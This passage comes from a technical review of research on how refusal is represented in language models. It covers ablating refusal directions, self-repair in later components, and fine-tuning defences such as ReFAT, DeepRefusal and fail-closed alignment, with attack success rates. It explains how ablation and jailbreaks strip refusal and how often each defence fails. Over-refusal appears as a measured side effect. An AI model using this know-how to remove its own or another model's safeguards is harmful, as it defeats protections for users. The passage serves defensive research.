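Another source of repair is anti-erasure. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit, and a later neuron responds to that contribution by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, the top repairing neuron among the 11,008 in the final MLP offset 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. The neurons responsible differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda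 do not report what share of the total repair comes from anti-erasure, partly because the outputs of many other neurons also change slightly, and these changes largely cancel out.

Anti-erasure makes an ablation look less damaging, but it can't sustain refusal alone. Once x is removed, the neuron has nothing to subtract, so it contributes nothing. Something else must push the model towards refusal, as the constant term of 1.5 did for the toy counterweight.

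### Compensation as a fixed response

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single mechanism, but in October 2026 Ahmad and colleagues argued that it does. On their account, an ablation changes an upstream signal but not how a later component responds to it, so what looks like repair is the component's usual response to the new value.

To test this, they varied the signal in steps, using pairs of statements that were identical except that one was true and the other false. If an upstream activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 and contrast Δ = a′ − a, then a dose λ sets the activation to

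a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint, and −1 sets it to the partner's value. Suppose the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. For the true statement, doses of 1, 0 and −1 give 6, 4 and 2. Deleting the activation sets it to 0, which is a dose of −2, well past the value for the false statement. For the false statement, the same deletion is a dose of +2, so it strengthens the signal that the statement is false. Marshall and colleagues raise a closely related objection to treating zero as neutral.

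The experiment used four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53–57% of the effect on the true/false verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed the dose on these neurons and measured what 81 later directions contributed. They measured each contribution, E, by giving the later direction the value it had on the partner statement, under the same dosing rule, and recording how much of the margin for the correct answer was lost. They fitted the line E(λ) = own + γλ at doses λ of 1, 0 and −1. The slope γ differed reliably from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. It was negative for 52 of these, the counterweights, and positive for the other 16, which they call relays. They then tested the fitted lines, unchanged, at doses of ½ and −½. The median error was 9% of a direction's response range, and R², the share of variance explained, ranged from 0.65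 to 0.91 across the models.

One counterweight neuron in Gemma-2-9B contributed about −2.1 in the clean run and +1.1 at a dose of −1. Linear interpolation gives −0.5 at the midpoint, where the core's true/false signal is removed, so the neuron would still push slightly against the correct answer there. Most of its apparent repair up to that point is a weaker push against the correct answer, as in anti-erasure.

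The size of the slope could also be partly predicted from the models' weights, without running them. The more strongly a direction read from the stream along the line where the core writes, the steeper its slope tended to be (rank correlation 0.73). This supports the claim that the coupling exists before the ablation.

These results come from a verdict read from one answer token and from a circuit in GPT-2 small that predicts names. In that circuit, seven of the ten heads tested fit the law, and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues chose their candidate directions for promoting or suppressing words such as "true" and "wrong", so the ratio of counterweights to relays may differ elsewhere. The responses mostly level off beyond a dose of −1. It is not yet known whether the law applies when a model writes a longer answer, such as a refusal.

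### A switch or a line

In the toy network, removing the upstream signal in steps distinguished a backup from a counterweight, because the backup changed abruptly while the counterweight changed steadily. Ahmad and colleagues' tests at intermediate doses are evidence against an abrupt change at a single threshold shared by all prompts.

They are less decisive about thresholds that differ between prompts. Suppose a backup outputs 2 once enough of the signal has been removed, and on four prompts that happens at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% removal. Its average output at those steps is 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which forms a straight line even though the backup switches on abruptly for each prompt. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to results from hundreds of statement pairs, and they acknowledge that their held-out doses show a smooth response but don't rule out other smooth curves. Researchers can look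 for switches by plotting each prompt separately.

For refusal, she could pair each harmful request with a similarly worded harmless one. She would then shift the harmful prompt's projection onto the refusal direction step by step towards the harmless prompt's value, and record how much each later component contributes to the refusal margin at each step.

The name-prediction circuit in GPT-2 small shows how hard it can be to choose between these descriptions. The model reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should predict "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the circuit as having dormant backups. Removing the three main heads that copy the name lowered the margin between "Mary" and "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

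The group was already contributing 0.57, so it wasn't entirely dormant, and its contribution grew as Gong and colleagues removed more of the main heads. That fits a counterweight, but it also fits several backups with different thresholds. Removing heads one by one doesn't control the amount removed finely enough to distinguish the two.

Under both descriptions, the heads' response should protect the prediction, and the frozen-downstream test confirms that it does. When Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads and held the eight backups at their clean outputs, the margin fell to about 1.72, which is 0.57 lower than when the backups could respond. The loss without the backups' response was about 0.85, so the response restored roughly two-thirds of it.

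They also checked whether the backups were simply reacting to damage. They removed 16 other sets of three heads, each chosen because removing it did similar damage, and tested whether the backups still stood out from other heads. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, these sets averaged 0.40, compared with about 0.94 for the original set. A refusal study could use the same control by ablating an unrelated direction that disturbs the output equally and checking whether the same later components respond.

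### Refusal features that start silent

The most direct evidence of compensation in refusal comes from Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*. They used sparse autoencoders to search Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for small sets of features whose removal made the model answer a harmful prompt. They found such sets for about 600 of 861 prompts in Llama and about 280 in Gemma.

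Some features in these sets were inactive on the prompts for which they seemed to matter. Removing a feature whose value is already zero should have no effect, but when Prakash and colleagues left the inactive features out of the ablation, the number of prompts answered fell to 372 in Llama and 103 in Gemma. They conclude that removing the active features lets the inactive ones become active and restore refusal.

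The silent features are inactive in the clean run, so setting them to zero holds them at their clean values. This makes the comparison a frozen-downstream test of those features, and it also means they weren't a second carrier of refusal that had been active all along. On roughly 230 prompts in Llama and 180 in Gemma, refusal survived only if the silent features were free to change, which is good evidence that something downstream compensated.

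It is less clear that these features act as a backup detector of harm. Of Llama's silent features, 74% became active on system tokens after the ablation, and about 97% of those fired on the marker that opens the text. These models process text from left to right, so a feature that fires on the opening marker has no information about the request that follows and can't be detecting harm in it. Its activation might instead be a side effect of the ablation that changes refusal indirectly, through later tokens that draw on the marker.

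Prakash and colleagues found that forcing these features on at the marker could change the answers to harmless prompts. Gemma described meditation as harmful and, at higher strengths, refused to discuss it. Llama only produced stray repetitions of "no". So in Gemma at least, the features can push towards refusal without carrying information about the request.

The controls leave some doubt. Removing the same number of random active features made Llama answer no prompts and Gemma answer five, but the relevant comparison is with random silent features. In a follow-up analysis, the paper describes discarding prompts where removing the silent features alone had no impact. If those features are a dormant backup, removing them alone should have no impact, so either the description is reversed or the analysis kept the wrong cases. Autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds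 may also share only about 30% of their features, so another training run might not produce the same ones.

### One layer, a band or every layer

Jalal-Kamali cut at all 80 layers as a precaution, because after a cut at one layer, later layers could write the direction again. It is also possible to measure whether they do. Let p be the projection onto the refusal direction in the clean run and p′ the projection after a cut at layer ℓ. The amount regenerated by a later layer k is

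(p′_k − p′_ℓ) − (p_k − p_ℓ)

This subtracts whatever the intervening layers would have written anyway. In the table, the cut is at layer 10.

| What later layers do | Clean projection at layers 10 and 20 | After the cut | Regenerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write nothing | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Write 2 in every run | 2, 4 | 0, 2 | 0 |
| Restore what is missing | 2, 2 | 0, 2 | 2 |

The second and third rows look the same after ablation, so a researcher who measures only the ablated run can't tell them apart. She should repeat the measurement on harmless prompts, and again after ablating a random direction, to check that the later layers' response is specific to refusal.

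A regenerated direction affects refusal only if it returns before the model uses it. Comparing ablation at one layer, a band of neighbouring layers and all layers helps to locate that point. Arditi and colleagues reported that ablating two or three middle layers could work as well as ablating all of them. In a further check on Qwen 1.8B, ablating a band of four layers was roughly as effective as ablating all of them. Someone replicating their work on other Qwen models saw little effect from ablating one to three layers and needed seven or more to match full ablation.

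The models differed, and the positions of the bands may have differed too. The replicator centred each band on the layer the direction came from, which needn't be the layer where the model reads it. The replicator also couldn't induce refusal by adding the direction, so the set-up may have differed in some other way.

If a narrow band is enough, later layers either don't restore the direction or restore it too late to affect refusal. If only a wide band works, later layers may be regenerating the direction, the model may be reading it at several depths, or several layers may be writing it independently. The formula above separates regeneration from independent writing, but neither group reported that measurement.

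A null result at one early layer, such as the one Khindkar and Povarova got for Gemma's harmful-content features at layer 9, is just as ambiguous. Later layers could have rebuilt the signal, or it may not have formed by layer 9. If the signal is weak at layer 9 in a clean run, later layers had little to rebuild.

Removing the main refusal direction at every layer of a fine-tuned model prevents later layers from regenerating it, but they could still compensate along another direction. This may have happened in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Llama, which kept 94% of its refusals after such a removal. Only a frozen-downstream test or a similar measurement would show whether it did.

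### The layer-12 experiment

An informal 2026 experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct led to a conclusion about redundancy based on ablations at many layers. It compared three ablations on 100 harmful requests, using a continuous refusal score based on the model's logits. Lower scores mean a stronger tendency to comply.

| Ablation | Requests answered | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12's direction, removed at all 32 layers | 97% | −3.67 |
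| Each layer's own direction, removed at that layer | 97% | −0.98 |
| Each layer's own direction, sparing layer 12 | 98% | −0.96 |

Layer 12 had been the most effective single layer to cut, but sparing it made no difference. The experimenter concluded that no single layer is necessary and that refusal is encoded redundantly across layers.

Sparing layer 12 from the cuts can't show whether that layer is necessary for refusal if its direction is similar to layer 13's. The residual stream accumulates, so whatever layer 12 writes is still there at layer 13, where the cut removes it along with everything written earlier. Suppose layer 12 is the only layer that writes refusal, and it writes 2. Sparing it leaves the 2 in place until the cut at layer 13 sets the projection to 0, and the model answers. The model also answers if layer 12 writes nothing.

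The results also lack the pattern we would expect from redundancy, since refusal disappeared under all three ablations. The 97% and 98% figures differ by one request, and the experimenter found that the apparent refusals left by the first two ablations were compliant answers that contained a word on the search list.

A better test would remove only what layer 12's own blocks add along the refusal direction, without ablating the residual stream itself. If refusal survived this removal at layer 12 alone and at another layer alone, but not at both together, that would be some evidence of redundancy across layers. Ruling out compensation would still require a run with downstream activations held fixed.

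### Running the frozen-downstream test on refusal

The researcher runs the model on the same harmful prompt three times: normally, with the direction ablated, and with the direction ablated while the outputs of chosen later components are held at their values from the first run. If the refusal margins are 8, 5 and 1, the ablation directly removed 7 (8 − 1), and the later components' response restored 4 (5 − 1).

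She must not freeze the components that turn the direction into a refusal. These should contribute less to refusal after the ablation, while compensating components should contribute more, so she can freeze only the ones whose contribution rises. The two groups are easier to separate if she works with heads or neurons instead of whole layers. She should choose the components on one set of prompts and run the test on another, since a choice based on noise will look convincing on the prompts used to make it.

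Contributions read directly from the logits leave out components that act through later layers. Gong and colleagues include these by removing each candidate before and after the main ablation and ranking the candidates by how much more their removal matters afterwards. On the name task, freezing the eight top-ranked heads lowered the margin by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, though the random result varied widely. The method was less reliable in twelve further tests. The ranking agreed with measured repair in eleven of them, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

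Normalisation needs a separate run in which the scaling factors are also held at their clean values. When Gong and colleagues did this, their score for identifying the backup heads rose from 0.94 to 0.98, so rescaling had been obscuring the backup heads' response rather than creating it. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. However, they swapped activations instead of deleting them, and they warn that their result doesn't apply to deletions, which tend to reduce the norm of the residual stream.

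Freezing components is also difficult because refusal unfolds over a whole answer. The model refuses in the clean run but may answer differently after the ablation. Once the two answers differ, the outputs saved from the clean run belong to different text and are not suitable for freezing. The researcher can freeze components while the model processes the prompt and unfreeze them before it generates the answer, but this misses any compensation that begins during the answer.

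She can instead measure the margin at the first word, but this also has risks. When Khindkar and Povarova switched off the harmful-content features at layer 31 in Gemma, some refusals changed from "I cannot provide instructions" to warnings such as "This is a dangerous request". With a margin based on the word "I", she would mistake that change for a loss of refusal.

### Combinations the model never produces

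Rushing and Nanda warn that an ablation can put a model into a state that no input would produce, where its behaviour is hard to interpret. Freezing the outputs of later components makes this worse, because it combines an ablated stream with outputs computed from an intact one.

This can make a redundant network look like a compensating one. Suppose u is 4 and v is 2 in the clean run, and a later eraser subtracts half of u. As in the earlier toy network, the model refuses if the total is above 1.

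| Run | u | Eraser | v | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | −2 | 2 | 4 | refuses |
| u cut | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | refuses |
| v cut | 4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | refuses |
| Both cut | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | answers |
| u cut, eraser frozen | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 | answers |

Here u and v are redundant. In the frozen run, though, the eraser keeps subtracting 2 after u is removed. This cancels v, which the eraser never does in normal operation, so the model answers. A researcher who knew only that freezing ended the refusal might wrongly conclude that a dormant backup had been sustaining it.

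She can detect the mistake by freezing later components separately at their clean outputs. Freezing whatever writes v changes nothing, because v is 2 in both runs. The model answers only when she freezes the eraser, but the eraser writes nothing after u is cut, so it can't be sustaining the refusal.

Smaller cuts also reduce the mismatch. If she removes only a quarter of u, the total is 3.5 with the eraser free and 3 with it frozen, and the network refuses either way. She can tell from the difference that the eraser offsets half of each unit removed, without forcing the network into an unnatural state. But a small cut would miss a backup that switches on only when most of u is gone, so she still needs to repeat the frozen and unfrozen runs across the whole range of doses.

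## Fine-tuning that tries to spread refusal

Developers have tried to build in the redundancy that ordinary refusal training doesn't seem to provide. Some vary the refusals in the training data. Others remove the refusal direction during training, so that the model has to learn to refuse without it. Models trained in these ways often keep refusing after that direction is ablated, but they may have learned to compensate for the loss instead of gaining a second representation of refusal.

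### Why ordinary training concentrates refusal

Refusals in training data tend to open with the same few words. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) argues that this repetition helps concentrate refusal in a single direction. The evidence comes from OLMo-2-1B, a small open model with 16 layers.

During fine-tuning, the model learns to raise the probability of the first token of each example answer. For example i, whose answer begins with token t, the gradient at the last layer (the direction in activation space in which the training loss rises fastest) is

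g_i = W p_i − w_t

Here w_t is the vector the model uses to score token t, and W p_i is the average of all the tokens' vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. Training moves the activation the opposite way, towards w_t. If every refusal begins with "I", training pushes the activations of all harmful prompts towards the same vector.

Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank. Take the activation on each harmful prompt, subtract the mean harmless activation, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix. Then

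stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

where σ₁² is the total squared length of the rows along the direction in which they extend furthest, σ₂² is the same for the next direction at right angles to it, and so on. The stable rank is 1 if all the rows lie on one line, and it grows as they spread out.

In an earlier example, harmless activations averaged (0, 0), and half the harmful prompts were at (4, 0) and half at (0, 4), which gives a stable rank of 2. If all the harmful prompts were at (2, 2) instead, the difference-in-means direction would be the same but the stable rank would be 1. Ablating that direction would then remove everything that distinguished the harmful prompts, whereas in the earlier example it leaves them at (2, −2) and (−2, 2).

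Stable rank can also be computed for the refusals' first tokens. If each distinct first token gets its own axis, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of refusals that begin with the most common token. It is 2 for a dataset in which half the refusals begin with "I", however varied the other half is, and 16 for a dataset with 16 equally common first tokens.

Labunets tested whether refusal training moves OLMo's activations along the refusal direction by taking one small training step towards a refusal for each harmful prompt in a set, recording how the activation changed, and then undoing the step. In a middle layer, the average change pointed towards refusal, while steps towards compliant answers or random English words moved activations the other way. The changes had stable ranks of only about 1 to 3, close to those of the harmful activations. Their main axis matched the refusal direction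 only partly, with an average cosine of 0.56. Because OLMo had already learned to refuse, the test shows how further training would move its activations, not how it acquired the refusal direction.

Stable rank can't be the only thing that affects how many refusals ablation removes. Labunets compared checkpoints that OLMo's developers released after successive stages of training. Ablation removed far fewer refusals at the first fine-tuned checkpoint than at later ones, although the refusal direction and the stable rank hardly changed.

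### More varied and longer refusals

If repeated openings concentrate refusal, then varying them should spread it. Labunets tested this by fine-tuning OLMo to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening tokens in equal shares. The models were compared at the first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions. With more openings, the stable rank was higher and ablation removed fewer refusals. The largest fall in refusal rate that ablation caused at any point in training was 55 percentage points with eight openings and 37.5 with sixteen, a difference of seven questions.

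Labunets fitted each direction on the same questions used to test it, so the surviving refusals can't be due to a direction that failed to carry over to new prompts. They also don't show that the model has redundant refusal directions. Each question came with one refusal, so the model may have learned different directions for different groups of questions, without a backup for any group, as in the earlier case where half the prompts depended on u and half on v. A researcher could test this by fitting a direction for each refusal opening and ablating it on the questions that the model refuses with that opening. Labunets leaves ablating several directions to future work, and doesn't expect varied refusals to be a complete defence.

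In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah and colleagues (2025) train models on longer refusals that discuss the request and give reasons for declining it. This spreads refusal over many token positions, and they report that the resulting models keep most of their refusals after ablation. Length alone shouldn't protect a model from an ablation applied at every position. It could help if the model uses different directions while writing the explanation, because a direction fitted at the end of the prompt would miss these. Fitting directions at token positions within the answer might find them.

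### Removing the direction during training

A more direct approach is to remove the refusal direction while the model learns to refuse. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) call their version ReFAT in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. They had found that four kinds of jailbreak shift activations against the refusal direction, and that the jailbreaks mostly fail if the lost component is restored. Ablating the direction could therefore simulate these attacks during training, with much less computation than generating attack prompts.

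Every four training steps, ReFAT recomputes each layer's difference-in-means direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. The model then learns to refuse harmful requests, with the direction removed about half the time, and to answer harmless requests with nothing removed. Yu and colleagues compared this with ordinary refusal training on the same data. The table gives attack success rates under ablation.

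| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT | ReFAT without ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% | 7.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% | 5.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% | 5.2% |

In Llama and Mistral, ordinary refusal training helped much less, so most of the improvement came from removing the direction during training rather than from the extra refusal examples. In Gemma, ordinary refusal training alone achieved about two-thirds of the improvement. The models also still answered most safe questions that look dangerous. On XSTest, compliance stayed at about 97% in Llama and 89% in Gemma, and fell from 92.4% to 88.4% in Mistral.

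In their tests, Yu and colleagues replaced the ablated component with its average over harmless prompts, because Llama-3-8B's activations on those prompts are not centred on zero along the refusal direction. This makes a failure caused by unnatural activations less likely. They do not make clear whether the direction came from the original model or the trained one. If it came from the original, the surviving refusals could depend on a direction that had moved during training.

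In some of Yu and colleagues' sample answers, the ablation only partly works. When asked for help cracking passwords, the ablated original model began "A challenging task!" and complied. The ablated ReFAT model lost its stock opening and began "The not-so-simple question!", but still refused a few words later. There are only a few such examples, but they suggest that a refusal margin measured at the first word could badly underestimate how much refusal survives in these models.

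### Random removal across layers and positions

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe DeepRefusal, which removes the refusal direction at random layers and token positions during fine-tuning. They compute the direction once, from the original model, and keep it fixed throughout training. On each pass, they select each layer with probability p, then each token position within the selected layers with the same probability. At p = 0.5, this removes the direction at about a quarter of the possible sites. They also train the model to refuse after the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, but this part isn't needed for resistance to ablation. Without it, ablation succeeded on at most 0.2% of prompts in Llama-3-8B.

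Xie and colleagues tested most of their models with both the original model's refusal direction and the trained model's own. The results for Llama-3-8B show why both tests are necessary.

| p | Attack success, original model's direction | Attack success, trained model's own direction | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
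| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

At p = 0.3, the model looks fairly robust if a researcher ablates only the old direction. Ablating the model's own direction still removes most of its refusals, so training seems to have moved refusal to a new direction without spreading it. At p = 0.5 and above, neither ablation removes most refusals.

Over-refusal also rises, and the model trained at p = 1 refuses half of the harmless test prompts. At this setting, the old direction is never available during training, so the model has to learn another way to refuse, but the old direction is available again when the model runs normally. If both then push towards refusal, more borderline requests would cross the threshold, which could explain the over-refusal. The model could also just have become more cautious in general.

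The results vary between models. In Llama-2-7B, DeepRefusal reduced the attack success rate to 0.0% when the attack ablated the old direction, but only to 36.9% when it ablated the fine-tuned model's own direction. After ordinary refusal training, the rates were 20.7% and 73.3%, a larger gap. Refusal training alone can therefore move the direction far enough that an attack using the old one appears to fail.

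Removing the direction at only some layers during training may also teach a model to regenerate it. If training removes the direction at layer 10 but not at layer 15, layer 15 can write it again and restore the refusal. Xie and colleagues say they aim to make the model rebuild refusal after it has been suppressed, which fits regeneration at least as well as redundancy. If the test ablation covered every layer, regeneration alone shouldn't explain the low success rates at p = 0.5 and above, but compensation along another direction could.

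Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing the directions during training, as ReFAT does. Ablating the resulting model's own direction succeeded on 75.8% of prompts, compared with the 10.4% that Yu and colleagues reported for ReFAT. Yu and colleagues' ablation was weaker, which makes any defence look better and may explain part of this difference. In the original Llama-3-8B, it succeeded on only 53.3% of prompts, compared with 92.5% for Xie and colleagues' ablation.

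### Fail-closed alignment

Coalson and Hong claim that the several refusal directions in ordinary models aren't functionally redundant, because ablating one is enough to break refusal. They call such models fail-open, since a partial failure leads to compliance. They also found that six kinds of jailbreak weakened activation along this direction by up to 83%.

The argument shows that a single cut is enough to break these models, which is what matters for security, but it is less convincing as a claim about their internal structure. A difference-in-means direction combines all the carriers present where it was fitted, so one cut can remove two redundant carriers at once. To show that the directions aren't redundant, Coalson and Hong would have to separate them and ablate each alone.

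Their training method tries to create redundancy by repeating the following steps ten times:

1. Search the current model for a refusal direction by gradient descent, starting from the difference in means.
2. Add it to the directions found so far, and remove their whole span (every combination of them) from the activations on harmful prompts, at all layers and positions.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful prompts in this state.

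If the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that together cover the span, the removal is

x' = x − Q(Qᵀx)

When only one direction is removed, this is ordinary directional ablation. The original model wrote the refusals used for training, so they presumably keep its usual openings. Any spreading would then come from the ablation, not from the varied wording that Labunets studied.

A second term in the objective keeps the model helpful:

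loss = −log P(refusal | harmful prompt, span removed) + λ × KL(original model, trained model)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts, with nothing removed, have moved from the original's. Without this term, a model could satisfy the objective by refusing almost everything. In Gemma-2-2B, raising λ from 0 to 2 increased compliance with harmless prompts from 40.8% to 94.5%, while the average success rate of four jailbreaks rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%. Coalson and Hong chose λ = 1.

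The table shows their results before and after training. The jailbreak column is an average over six attacks, and the next two columns give attack success rates when they ablated a single direction.

| Model | Jailbreaks | Difference-in-means direction | Gradient-found direction | Compliance on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.2% → 1.0% | 66.5% → 1.5% | 63.5% → 0.0% | 72% → 46% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.9% → 0.5% | 92.0% → 0.0% | 93.0% → 17.0% | 98% → 92% |
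| Gemma-2-2B | 40.9% → 1.1% | 91.0% → 0.0% | 93.0% → 1.5% | 98% → 88% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.5% → 4.6% | 60.0% → 0.0% | 44.0% → 0.0% | 100% → 76% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% → 1.1% | not reported | not reported | 94% → 96% |

Both directions appear to have been refitted on each trained model, so these results are more informative than a test with the old direction alone. Compliance with ordinary harmless instructions stayed above 96% in every model. However, the drop on XSTest is serious in Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B, so some of the surviving refusals in those models may reflect greater caution.

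Coalson and Hong scored the ablated model's answers with the HarmBench classifier, which labels nearly all degenerate text as harmless, according to *Centered Ablation*. A success rate of 0% could therefore mean that the model refused or that it produced nonsense. Counting refusals and incoherent answers separately under ablation would distinguish the two. The papers on the other defences don't report these counts either.

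### The same model in different studies

Three of the studies tested Llama-3-8B after several kinds of fine-tuning, some of which don't involve refusal directions. One method adds examples in which the answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Continuous adversarial training alters the prompt's embeddings to provoke harmful answers, then trains the model to resist. Latent adversarial training does the same to the residual stream, using the most damaging changes. The table gives attack success rates after researchers ablated a direction. The rates from Xie and colleagues are for ablating the trained model's own direction. The last column comes from Coalson and Hong.

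| Training | Yu and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Coalson and Hong, difference in means | Coalson and Hong, gradient-found | Compliance on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 53.3% | 92.5% | 92.0% | 93.0% | 98% |
| Refusals after harmful openings | – | 77.7% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 26% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 36.5% | – | 0.0% | 13.5% | 18% |
| Latent adversarial training | 45.0% | 91.0% | 51.5% | 23.5% | 60% |
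| ReFAT | 10.4% | – | – | – | – |
| DeepRefusal | – | 0.2% | 16.0% | 37.5% | 70% |
| Fail-closed alignment | – | – | 0.0% | 17.0% | 92% |

Results for nominally the same training differ widely between studies. Training models to refuse after harmful openings left the attack success rate at 77.7% in one study and 2.0% in another. DeepRefusal was almost invulnerable in its developers' tests, but Coalson and Hong found a direction that succeeded on 37.5% of prompts. The groups used different directions, prompts and scoring, and sometimes trained their own copies of a model. The absolute rates are therefore weak evidence about a training method unless one group tests all the alternatives in the same way. Coalson and Hong come closest to this, but they left out ReFAT because they couldn't reliably reproduce its results.

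In these tests, two methods that never remove a refusal direction resisted ablation about as well as fail-closed alignment. But the models trained with them answered only 26% and 18% of the safe questions in XSTest, whereas the fail-closed model answered 92%. They may have resisted ablation mostly because they refuse anything that looks dangerous, and a harmful prompt may still look dangerous enough to refuse after ablation removes its main signal of harm. Fail-closed alignment is therefore the better candidate for redundancy in Llama-3-8B, even though its attack success rates aren't the lowest.

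A model that resists ablation does not necessarily have a scattered refusal signal. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), Abbas, Petrova and colleagues found that a model trained with latent adversarial training resisted ablation best among those they compared. But in all the models, refusal weakened most when they ablated the directions extracted from the adversarially trained model. The training seems to have made refusal harder to remove but its direction easier to estimate.

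### Are the fail-closed directions independent?

Coalson and Hong tested the ten directions they found while training Llama-3-8B by adding each one separately to activations on harmless prompts. Five directions reduced compliance below 80%, and three reduced it below 10%. The researchers also measured how strongly the directions were present in normal runs, using cosine similarity with the activations. On harmful prompts, the first five averaged 0.07 to 0.08, compared with at most 0.03 on harmless prompts. The last five were close to zero.

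The last five therefore don't look like redundant carriers, which would have to be active before the ablation. The first five are better candidates. Jailbreaks weakened all five at once, but to different degrees. Two of the attacks reduced the first two by 53–58% and the other three by 25–45%. So the directions are at least partly distinct, although they don't respond independently.

Coalson and Hong's main evidence for redundancy is that attacks succeeded only 1% of the time after they removed all ten directions, which suggests that something outside the ten sustains refusal. The training method explains this result, because by the last round it removes these ten directions and rewards the model for refusing anyway. On similar prompts, attacks using the single gradient-found direction in the earlier table succeeded 17% of the time. A new search can apparently find part of what sustains refusal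 that the ten directions miss.

Each round searches for a direction whose removal alone stops refusal. If the second round finds one, the first direction is still in place but can't keep the model refusing. The model may then have replaced the direction that carries refusal instead of adding a spare. Or the second direction might be a mixture of the old carrier and the new one, so that removing it weakens both. The method allows such mixtures because it rejects a new direction only if it lies almost entirely within the span of the earlier ones. The attack success rate for each round's direction would show when, if ever, the searches began to fail.

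Coalson and Hong removed the directions cumulatively, so they removed only the first by itself. To test for redundancy in the finished model, they would need to remove each of the five active directions separately, then keep each one in turn while removing the other four and anything else that sustains refusal.

### Spreading refusal over neurons

Other methods try to spread refusal over neurons instead of directions. NeuronGuard sets the neurons most associated with safety to zero during training so that other neurons learn to do the same job. This could make the model harder to break by disabling neurons, but it might not add a second direction that carries refusal, since many neurons can write to the same direction in the residual stream.

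Coalson and Hong tested whether their own training had a similar effect. They ranked neurons by the size of their weights and inputs, selected those that mattered on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones, and set them to zero. They repeated this with many cut-offs and compared the attack success rate with the loss of accuracy on general benchmarks. Three of the four original models reached a success rate of at least 85% with less than an 8% drop in accuracy. None of the trained models passed 85% until accuracy had dropped by about 19%. Llama-3-8B, the most robust of the original models, reached 88% with a 13% drop, while its trained version reached only 78% with a drop of nearly 25%.

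They conclude that training made the neuron-level representation of safety more redundant. The results show that refusal became harder to separate from general ability, but this could also happen without added redundancy if refusal came to depend on neurons that the model uses for other tasks. Removing those neurons would damage general ability even if each were indispensable to refusal. The success rates are also less reliable where accuracy fell most, because Coalson and Hong scored these answers by their opening phrases, so a damaged model that no longer writes a stock refusal would count as compliant.

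### Redundancy or learned compensation

Training a model to refuse under ablation doesn't specify what it should do when nothing is ablated. In fail-closed alignment, the refusal term applies only when the earlier directions are ablated, so it could be satisfied by a new carrier of refusal that is always active or by a backup that activates only under ablation. ReFAT and DeepRefusal also train on intact activations, but the original direction can already produce refusal there, so this training does little to keep a second carrier active.

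A conditional backup might suit the harmlessness term better. A carrier that is always active can push borderline requests over the refusal threshold, as may have happened in DeepRefusal at high values of p. A backup that stays inactive in normal runs wouldn't affect those requests. But it has to detect that the usual direction is missing and still identify the request as harmful, which may be harder to learn than a second constant signal.

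The best published evidence for redundancy over a silent backup is that the first five fail-closed directions are active in normal runs. Coalson and Hong found directions two to five after they had begun training the model to refuse without the first, and all four are present in the finished model before any ablation. But an active direction could also grow stronger after an ablation, and a refusal could depend on that increase. For example, if the model refuses above 1, and the second direction contributes 0.7 normally but 1.4 once the first is removed, the refusal survives only because the second direction compensates.

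None of these studies reports a frozen-downstream test, so none rules out learned compensation. The fail-closed Llama-3-8B would be a good model for this test. A researcher could remove the first direction and freeze whichever later components would otherwise strengthen the other four. If the model still refused, the other directions would have been strong enough without that boost. If it answered, and smaller cuts ruled out an artefact of the freezing, the training would have taught the model to compensate.

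## A case read through: adversarial fine-tuning of Mistral-7B

Fine-tuning could also move refusal to a new direction without adding a second one. Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* that adversarial training did this to Mistral-7B. But when they removed the new direction, the model refused more.

### Two training runs

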